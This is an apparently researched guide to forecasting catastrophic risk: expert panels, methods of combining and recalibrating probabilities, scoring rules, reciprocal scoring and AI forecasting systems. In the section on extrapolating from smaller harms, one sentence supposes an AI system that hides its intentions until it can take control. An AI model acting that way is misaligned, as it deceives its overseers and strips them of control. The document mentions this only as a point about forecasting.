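|---|---|
| What the technology can do | What score did a new AI system get on a benchmark whose results are still unpublished? |
| How much it helps attackers | In an unpublished experiment, how much faster did people with AI finish part of an attack? |
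| Whether defences hold | What share of simulated intrusions did a company's security team stop last year? |
| How much damage follows | How much did a little-known past power failure cost? |

The organiser can also use questions whose answers will be known within a few months. The questions should have answers that depend on different causes, because one good year for AI research may raise ten benchmark scores above expectations. Members must not know the answers or be able to look them up, which is difficult to ensure when the best-informed specialists helped produce the data.

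The test questions used to set Cooke's weights become less relevant in the later steps of the argument. An expert who is good at estimating intrusion rates may have no special insight into whether humanity could recover from losing control of AI systems. The organiser could therefore use Cooke's weights for the early steps and equal weights for the later ones. This takes more work than using one set of weights, but it avoids treating skill with recent data as skill at predicting unprecedented events.

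### Three ways to combine five estimates

Suppose five panel members put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The mean is 6.3% and the median is 1%. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for simulated totals, is 1.5%. The table shows how these results change when one member's estimate becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest estimate is one in a million | Highest estimate is 90% |
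|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.3% | 6.3% | 19.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

The mean suits someone who thinks each member is equally likely to be right, for the reason that Bates's readers gave. It also preserves expected losses. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the five members' expected death tolls average 63,200, which equals the mean probability times a million. But the 25% estimate accounts for five of the mean's 6.3 percentage points, so anyone who uses the mean should read that member's reasons closely.

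The median suits a panel in which some members may have misread the question or answered carelessly, because a single wild answer hardly affects it. It also fairly describes a typical member's view. But as a guide to action, it can hide a serious warning. If two members of a five-person panel had good evidence for 90% and the other three answered 1%, the median would be 1%.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense when members have different evidence and state their beliefs carefully, even at very low probabilities. It also gives the same result whether the organiser updates the members' odds on new evidence before or after combining them. If a discovery triples everyone's odds, the geometric mean rises to 4.4% either way, while the ordinary mean gives 13.7% if the organiser updates first and 16.8% if the organiser combines first. However, one very low estimate can pull the combined estimate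 down, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. Before using the geometric mean, the organiser should ask whether a member who wrote "one in a million" had a reason to prefer that to one in 10,000.

For a decision about precautions, the mean is usually the best of the three, unless the organiser has a specific reason to distrust the highest estimates. The organiser should still publish all the individual estimates, because readers can't reconstruct them from a combined figure of 6.3%.

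Quantities without an upper limit, such as deaths or dollars lost, are harder to average. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than in a bell curve. Averages of such forecasts may never stabilise, however many experts the organiser adds. The median of the experts' combined distributions is more stable, but it leaves out the extreme losses that matter most in catastrophic risk.

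### Extremising and recalibrating

A combined forecast can be too timid when members hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose several doctors each do a different test on a patient, and each concludes that there is a 70% chance of a disease. Together the tests may justify much more than 70%, but every average of the three numbers is 70%. Extremising corrects for this by raising the combined odds to a power:

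new odds = (combined odds)^k, with k greater than 1

With k = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The method suits forecasters who have worked separately. After a long discussion, members have already heard each other's evidence, so extremising would count much of it twice.

It is also risky for low probabilities, since this formula pushes every forecast away from 50%. With k = 1.5, the 1.5% from the five estimates becomes 0.2%. But members who start from a low base rate and find reasons for concern have evidence that points upwards. If they all started from 0.1%, the organiser should push the forecast away from 0.1%:

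new odds = base odds × (combined odds / base odds)^k

With the same k, this gives 5.7%. The choice of starting point changes the answer by a factor of about 30, and a panel can't settle that choice by voting on the final probability.

Log-odds recalibration uses past results to decide the correction. The log-odds of a probability are the natural logarithm of its odds, so 50% has log-odds of zero. The organiser fits two numbers, a and b, to forecasts that have already resolved:

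new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A negative a lowers every forecast, which helps if the panel tends to overestimate how likely events are. A b above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, and a b below 1 moves them towards 50%. Extremising away from 50% means setting a = 0 and b = k. If a panel's past forecasts were too extreme, the organiser might find a = 0 and b = 0.8, which would raise a forecast of 1.5% to 3.4%.

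Fitting the correction requires many resolved forecasts from similar people on similar questions. A formula fitted to forecasts between 10% and 90% may work badly at 1%, and hardly any panel has enough resolved forecasts of rare disasters to test it there. Organisers of panels on rare disasters should therefore publish the uncorrected number first and show any corrected number as an alternative.

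### Estimating how much AI adds to cyber risk

Many AI companies' safety rules depend on what a model can do, and leave open how much harm it is likely to cause. Murray and colleagues, who work mainly at the organisation SaferAI, published a method in December 2025 for estimating the harm. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a wider area of risk, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
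2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose benchmarks that are relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
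6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

In step 5, the experts make conditional forecasts. For example, if a certain coding task is the hardest that an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group using that system to write a certain kind of malicious program? The answers can be reused when better systems appear, because only the benchmark result has to change.

The companion study by Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. To reduce the work, the organisers skipped factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI. Even so, one scenario could take up to a month of part-time work.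 For the wider set of scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts.

In each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that person's ranges, and calculates the yearly damage. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of possible losses, which is the equally weighted mean of the experts' distributions. Each run uses only one expert, which keeps that person's answers together. Bates's headline calculation for Carlsmith's premises did not do this.

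The human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their spread on quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. The researchers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as someone might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This suggests that some experts were much more willing than others to doubt their own answers when the group disagreed, though it doesn't show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

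AI systems available in autumn 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts did some simple calibration exercises, but the simulation gave everyone equal weight, and there was no record of the panel's accuracy on similar questions. The ranges also described uncertainty about average values, so the model probably understates the chance of an exceptionally damaging attack. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. Those predictions could later supply the test questions this panel lacked.

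### The 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much broader panel, which assessed 24 risks from AI in a three-round Delphi study. Between September and November 2025, 272 people from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed every round. Members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. In later rounds, they could revise their answers after seeing charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments.

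The researchers recruited members through direct invitations, recommendations from other members, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two routes, where they recruited 163 (20%) of the 826 people they invited. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Members rated only the risks on which they considered themselves experts, so each estimate came from between 34 and 163 people.

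Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval for the mean |
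|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

In a second scenario, where governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10% and all 24 were at least 5%. The survey didn't specify the efforts, so members may have imagined quite different policies.

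The 10% figures are probabilities of an event that causes either a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A loss just over that financial threshold would be smaller than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, by the comparison in Carlsmith's report. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion during testing because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that each year. In earlier tournaments, forecasters gave probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030 for catastrophes defined as 800 million deaths. Because these catastrophes are so much larger, the two sets of figures may be compatible. The Delphi results should not be used as estimates of the probability of human extinction.

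Adding the 24 probabilities would also be a mistake, because the same event could count under several categories. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same event. The study didn't include a question about the probability of at least one catastrophe, which would have been useful.

The recruitment method probably raised the estimates, because experts who nominate themselves and rate only their own specialities may be more worried than others in the field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their panel members had no record of accurate forecasting. They also report means, although members differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. As in the example of five estimates, a few high answers can put a mean far above the median. The individual answers are public, so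 readers can calculate the medians and see how many of the 18 risks stay above 10%.

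## Very small probabilities and forecasts that cannot be scored

A panel on rare disasters can't check its answers against a long record. When probabilities are very small, people's answers also change enormously depending on how the question is asked, and the usual scores hardly distinguish a good estimate from a bad one. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction if extinction occurred.

### The same people, asked twice

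The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose percentage answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, respondents first saw ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a fair coin (1 in 2), death from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The table gives the medians for extinction by 2100.

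| Cause | Public, percentages | Public, 1 in X with examples | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |

The median probability of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. In a world of 8 billion people, that is the difference between 400 million expected deaths and about 530, so a cost-benefit analysis could support or reject almost any precaution depending on which survey it used.

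The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change mattered. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that when his team cut the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of. Percentages can also mislead by being too high. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

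A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed the missing experiment, in which some people would see rare events written as percentages and others would see the same events written as odds, alongside more common events such as a die landing on five. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* provides a little evidence on format alone. People who estimated how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche sometimes gave lower answers, on average, than people who gave a percentage. But the median answers for the five danger levels ranged from 5 to 90, so we can learn little from them about risks of one in a million.

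Nobody knows how much the format affects experts. As of 2024, Karger's team had not tried the second version on specialists or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, because most specialists already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities. A smaller effect could still be very large. A thousandfold drop would take the superforecasters' 1% to 1 in 100,000. Some tournament forecasts were already far lower. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports values near one in ten trillion, and some exact zeros, mostly from superforecasters.

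### How little the scores differ

Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who says 0.1% has an expected Brier score only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 worse than one who says 1%. For a forecaster who says 0%, the difference is 0.0001. If an organiser pays $100 for a perfect forecast and deducts $100 times the Brier score, the forecaster who says 1% can expect to earn less than a cent more than the one who says 0.1%.

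Luck can easily outweigh a difference this small. The forecaster who said 0.1% scores better by 0.000099 each time the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.0179 each time it does, so the forecaster who said 1% comes out ahead only if the event happens in more than 0.55% of cases. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 independent events happens and the forecaster who said 0.1% wins. With 1,000 events, that forecaster still wins about 7% of the time.

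The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily than the Brier score, so it needs fewer events to tell the two forecasters apart. With 1,000 events, it ranks the worse forecaster higher only about 1% of the time. But with 100 events it does no better than the Brier score, because it can't penalize a forecaster for an event that hasn't happened.

An organiser needs roughly 1,000 independent events to tell a probability of 1% from one of 0.1% with reasonable confidence, and about ten million events to tell one in a million from one in ten million. Related disasters provide less evidence than independent ones, and human extinction can happen only once.

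### Better ways of asking

Morris (2023) notes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people have long been known to usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but to exaggerate them when asked to think about them. Some advocates of precaution conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. In a comment on the post, Stan Pinsent objects that people are probably more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about chances of one in 100 million.

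Writing probabilities as "1 in X" at least lets people express such differences. The avalanche survey used a slider that accepted only whole numbers, so respondents could not choose anything between 0% and 1%. The drawback of "1 in X" is that a larger X means a smaller risk, so an organiser should convert each answer to a percentage and ask the respondent to confirm it.

An organiser can start with comparisons to known risks instead of asking for a number. They ask whether extinction is more or less likely than, for example, a given person dying from lightning, then move up or down a list of risks until the respondent can't choose. Karger's follow-up shows that people can take the lowest item on the list as the answer. Organisers can measure this effect by giving randomly chosen groups different lists.

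On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold change takes up the same space. Pinsent suggests that respondents first choose a band, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The ends of the scale still matter because someone with no firm view may pick the middle, which is 1 in 100 on a scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 100,000 on a scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion.

Pinsent would also show people what their answers imply. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from any biological cause at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% implies that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to change one of the numbers. This catches contradictions, but consistent answers can still be a thousand times too high.

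Asking for the probability in words is another possible check. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* included a question with seven verbal answer categories because earlier research on flu vaccination had found that such questions may predict behaviour better than ones with a percentage scale. Verbal answers can't be used in a calculation, but they can show when a respondent calls a risk "very small" and then gives it a probability of 15%.

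Researchers can test all these formats on rare events with known frequencies. Karger suggests asking for the probability that a falling fridge will kill somebody. In 2024 he described a large experiment on low and mid-range probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. Among the first few hundred participants, some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger warned that the differences might not hold up. The team doesn't appear to have published the results.

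Researchers can also test forecasters in simulated worlds, where the right answer can be calculated or the simulation run many times. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used one to test language models on quantities whose growth accelerates but might suddenly stop, as in an epidemic. More capable models produced worse forecasts of the whole range of outcomes. Although this result is about language models, it is a reason to doubt that any forecaster's skill on ordinary questions carries over to extreme events.

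### Extrapolating from smaller harms

Forecasters can also predict disasters small enough to happen fairly often. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and specialists in the tournament expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. The institute will be able to score those forecasts and see whether the most accurate forecasters hold different views on extinction.

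To get from small disasters to large ones, we need a rule for how quickly they become rarer with size. A common choice is a power law. Write R(x) for the yearly rate of disasters that kill at least x people, x₀ for a size at which we know the rate, and a for how steeply the rate falls:

R(x) = R(x₀) × (x/x₀)^(−a)

Suppose a disaster kills at least a million people once every 50 years. If *a* is 0.5, a disaster that kills 8 billion comes about once every 4,500 years, a 2.2% chance per century. If *a* is 1, it comes once every 400,000 years, or 0.025% per century. A record of 20 past disasters might give an estimate of 0.7 for *a*, with a standard error of about 0.16, which would be compatible with both values of *a*.

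The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, that the records of smaller disasters are complete, and that the same process causes disasters of every size. If the last assumption is wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low. An epidemic may run out of people to infect long before it reaches everyone, so the power law would exaggerate the risk. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could take control might cause no smaller disasters first, and the estimate would be too low. Carlsmith expected smaller AI accidents to come first, and extrapolating from accidents depends on the same assumption.

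Dividing the range of death tolls into steps can make a forecaster's assumptions easier to see. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Morris's post, points out that the tournament asked about the deaths of 10% of humanity and about extinction, but about nothing in between. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would mean the deaths of 99.99994% of 8 billion people. Grilo suspects that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% to 99.99%, and suggests asking about intermediate levels. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, a 10% chance that such a disaster goes on to kill 99%, and a 1% chance that a disaster killing 99% leaves fewer than 5,000 people, the chance of extinction by this route is 0.01%. Only the early steps are likely ever to produce a useful record, so the final 1% would still be a judgment.

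### Why a bet on extinction can't pay its winner

Bets usually give people a reason to be accurate, but someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they are right. Even a buyer who puts the chance at 20% should therefore pay nothing for a contract that returns $1 if humanity dies out by 2100. Prizes based on Brier scores have the same flaw. The scores can be calculated only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 0% scores best, so a forecaster who cares only about the prize should say 0% whatever they believe.

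A bet on human extinction can be paid in advance. A sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and if humanity still exists in ten years, the worried person repays it with more interest than an ordinary loan would require. This works only for large risks. Someone who puts extinction within ten years at 25% should accept about 2.9 percentage points of extra interest a year, but someone who puts it at 1% should accept only 0.1, and doubts about whether the borrower will repay would usually matter more than such a small difference.

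Bets on smaller catastrophes have a milder version of the problem. *Forecasters what do they know* notes that forecasters live in the world they are predicting, and that the outcome of a bet can change the value of the currency it pays in. For example, money won by betting on a nuclear war may buy very little.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because the feedback comes so slowly. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had set out and tested the main method:

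1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Forecasters research the question, make a first estimate alone, and then discuss it within their team.
3. Each forecaster submits a number, knowing that the organiser will compare it with the other team's median.
4. The organiser pays a larger prize the smaller the squared distance between the two.

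Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea with a Schelling point, an answer people choose when they have to match each other without talking. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

But other answers can serve the same purpose. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they settle on any of these, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too in order to win.

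The method also depends on what forecasters think of one another. Write t for a forecaster's own estimate, m for the median they expect from the other team, and α and π for how much they care about the truth and the prize. With squared penalties, the best number to report is

report = (α·t + π·m) / (α + π)

A forecaster who expects the other team to give the same probability she believes has no incentive to misreport it. But a specialist who believes 5% and expects the other team to say 1% should report 3% if she cares equally about telling the truth and winning the prize, and 1% if she cares only about the prize. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have little reason to think their peers are biased. But nobody has such a record for extinction by 2100, and specialists and superforecasters do suspect each other of bias.

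Forecasters may also leave out evidence that the other team hasn't seen, but large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. To prevent laziness and cheating, Karger and colleagues suggest that judges rate forecasters' written reasons and that team members stay anonymous, so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on a number.

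The researchers first tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about the next few weeks, covering subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. They randomly assigned people recruited online to three groups, with 1,284 people in the final sample. The accuracy group could win prizes for accurate forecasts, the reciprocal group for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the lottery group by chance. The median standardised error in people's central estimates, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the researchers scored people's whole ranges, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = .03), but still better than the lottery group. So rewarding people for predicting a good panel's forecasts can motivate them almost as well as rewarding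 accuracy. The researchers didn't test very small probabilities, or questions on which the panel itself might be badly wrong.

In the second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 with no sudden change of policy and under 13 possible policies. The researchers told them to assume that each policy started immediately and that everything else stayed the same. Ordinary conditional forecasts would have been misleading because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe, so forecasters might predict more deaths with a mask rule even if they think masks save lives.

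The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020, but two teams can agree closely because they share the same mistake. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning large gatherings, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy. The forecasters also underestimated total deaths. Their median forecast was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by the end of September.

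Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of 15%. A difference of that size would hardly matter for a forecast of deaths, but the pressure to misreport would be greater for extinction, where the groups differ by a factor of six or more. Forecasters might also adopt a well-known estimate. In the interview, Karger recalls tournament participants who based their estimates on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

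The tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This is only weak evidence that the risks are low. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people strongly worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts. If people tend to assume others think as they do, those with typical opinions will predict the group well, whether or not the group is right.

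### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method that makes use of this tendency. His Bayesian truth serum gives people a multiple-choice question and asks them for two things, their own answer and the share of people they expect to choose each answer. The score has two parts:

score = ln(x / ȳ) + the sum over all answers of x·ln(y / x)

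Here x is the share of people who chose an answer, y is the share this person predicted, and ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part applies only to the answer the person chose, and rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and reaches its maximum of zero when the predicted shares are exactly right.

Suppose respondents are asked whether the probability of extinction by 2100 is above 1%. They all predict that 20% will say "yes", but 30% do. Those who said "yes" score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for their answer, and those who said "no" score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction.

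People don't know in advance which answer will be more common than predicted, but they can treat their own opinion as evidence that it is fairly common. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk is above 1% should therefore expect more people to share that view than the average respondent predicts, so their true answer is their best choice. This argument requires many respondents who start from the same assumptions, differ only in the evidence they have seen, and expect the others to answer honestly. Worried specialists and sceptics probably don't start from the same assumptions.

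Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Frank and others in which the Bayesian truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. Honest answers can still be wrong, and if everyone sincerely overestimates a risk, the method will not correct the error.

One advantage of the truth serum over reciprocal scoring is that people give their own opinion and their guess about others separately. An organiser who uses reciprocal scoring can do the same by asking for a private, unpaid estimate as well as the paid prediction. If a forecaster privately says 5% but predicts that the other team's forecast will be 1%, readers can see both numbers, and the 5% is the one to use as that person's probability.

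## Using AI systems as forecasters

Panel organisers can now ask language models, as well as people, for probabilities. On questions that resolve within weeks or months, the best AI forecasting systems are about as accurate as the best humans. Arguments about catastrophic risk need forecasts for 2050 or 2100, and it is much less clear that skill on short-term questions carries over to these.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

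The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses two kinds of question. A program writes "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and interest rates, and "market" questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Epoch AI points out that models can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows the outcomes when the models forecast. The institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi, the leader, the p-value was 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would often show a gap like this by chance. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which usually take more judgment.

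The human side of this comparison is out of date because superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in its reply *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and hardly updated, although their normal method includes teamwork and updating. Entrants also see the current market price for each market question. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that by August, 442 entrants had scored worse than that price and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it.

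In a more recent comparison, the forecasting site Metaculus has a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions each season. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and, according to Metaculus, −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the summer score at −0.26 (p = 0.935). The true gap could plausibly be about six points in either direction, so the high p-value doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the open Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, however, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

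### How a forecasting system works

A forecasting system usually involves more than asking a chatbot a question. Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects recent articles and discards any that are irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model produces the final number from their reasoning.

Builders also often run the same model several times and average its answers, which vary from run to run. Averaging reduces this random variation but doesn't remove errors that appear in every run. Many builders finish with the log-odds recalibration described earlier. Some also limit how extreme their forecasts can be, so that one misread question can't ruin a season's score.

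Capping a system's probabilities can do harm when the subject is a rare catastrophe. A system with a floor of 1% can't express a probability of 0.01%, however good its research, and a tournament score wouldn't reveal the problem.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. At its launch in September, it used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models run weekly. Each chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard shows the unweighted median of their probabilities.

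The table gives the medians as of 10 September 2026. "Catastrophe" here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and the second column includes only catastrophes whose proximate cause is AI.

| Period | AI-caused catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
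| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Opus 5 gave a 1.5% probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. (The institute's human experts gave 2% on a similar question.) The median of the four models' forecasts was about 6%, so the middle two, from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, must add up to about 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least about 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore the only model with a much lower forecast, and the mean of all four was about 5.3%. More than nine-tenths of the median risk to 2050 falls after 2030, so years of scoring would still leave most of this forecast unchecked.

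AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. An incident can reach a severity level through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage, so these are not forecasts of deaths alone. One level, for example, is set at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in economic damage.

The dashboard's conditional forecasts use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model first predicts the highest score any AI system will have in six months. It then forecasts the risk twice more, once assuming the score is above its median prediction and once assuming it is below. The two cases are equally likely because they are split at the median, so the two risks should average to the model's unconditional forecast. If a model gives 0.47% overall and 0.6% for the higher half, it should give 0.34% for the lower half.

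In September the median prediction for March 2027 was a score of 176. When each model assumed its own 75th-percentile score instead, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. This allows a check before 2030. If the score is that high in March 2027, and nothing else important has changed, the dashboard's forecast should rise by about the same factor.

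As with the forecasts about mask rules, the factor of 1.42 doesn't show how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because a high score might come with a fiercer race between companies. The models may also be weak at conditional questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers there are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

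### Models as members of a Delphi panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, published in February 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany ran a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. They gave each of five copies of a model a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and used a sixth copy as the organiser.

No one can observe most quantities in a risk model, so the researchers began with quantities they could check. They used three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and had a panel estimate it from the others in a single round. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

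| Benchmark | Correlation with true results (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

These results are strong, but the task was fairly easy because the panels could see how similar agents had done. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. On CyberGym, the panels' errors were largest when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had seen. Their ranges were also too narrow to serve as confidence intervals, containing the true value in only 39–80% of cases.

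The researchers then repeated three human elicitations with AI models. In the first, two panels had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two panels differed by 16.6. So a model's estimates can be close to one expert panel's but far from another's.

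The second was the ransomware study with nine human experts. The models came close to the human medians on probabilities but diverged on counts, such as the number of attackers, and gave much lower figures for ransom payments. The payment question was meant to be about the amount paid when a victim does pay. Four of the five panellists in each model panel had instead multiplied the briefing's average payment of $550,000 by its 30% chance that a victim pays, which gives $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median.

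The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human figure of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The original 2019 study may have been in the models' training data, but they evidently didn't just repeat it. Across all three studies, models and people agreed most near known starting values and less as they extrapolated further.

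### From next month's questions to 2050

There is a reasonable argument for trusting a good short-term forecaster on long-term questions, because both kinds of question require finding comparison classes, weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence. An AI system that does this well on hundreds of unrelated subjects probably has some general skill, which is a better reason to trust its forecasts than most pundits can offer for theirs.

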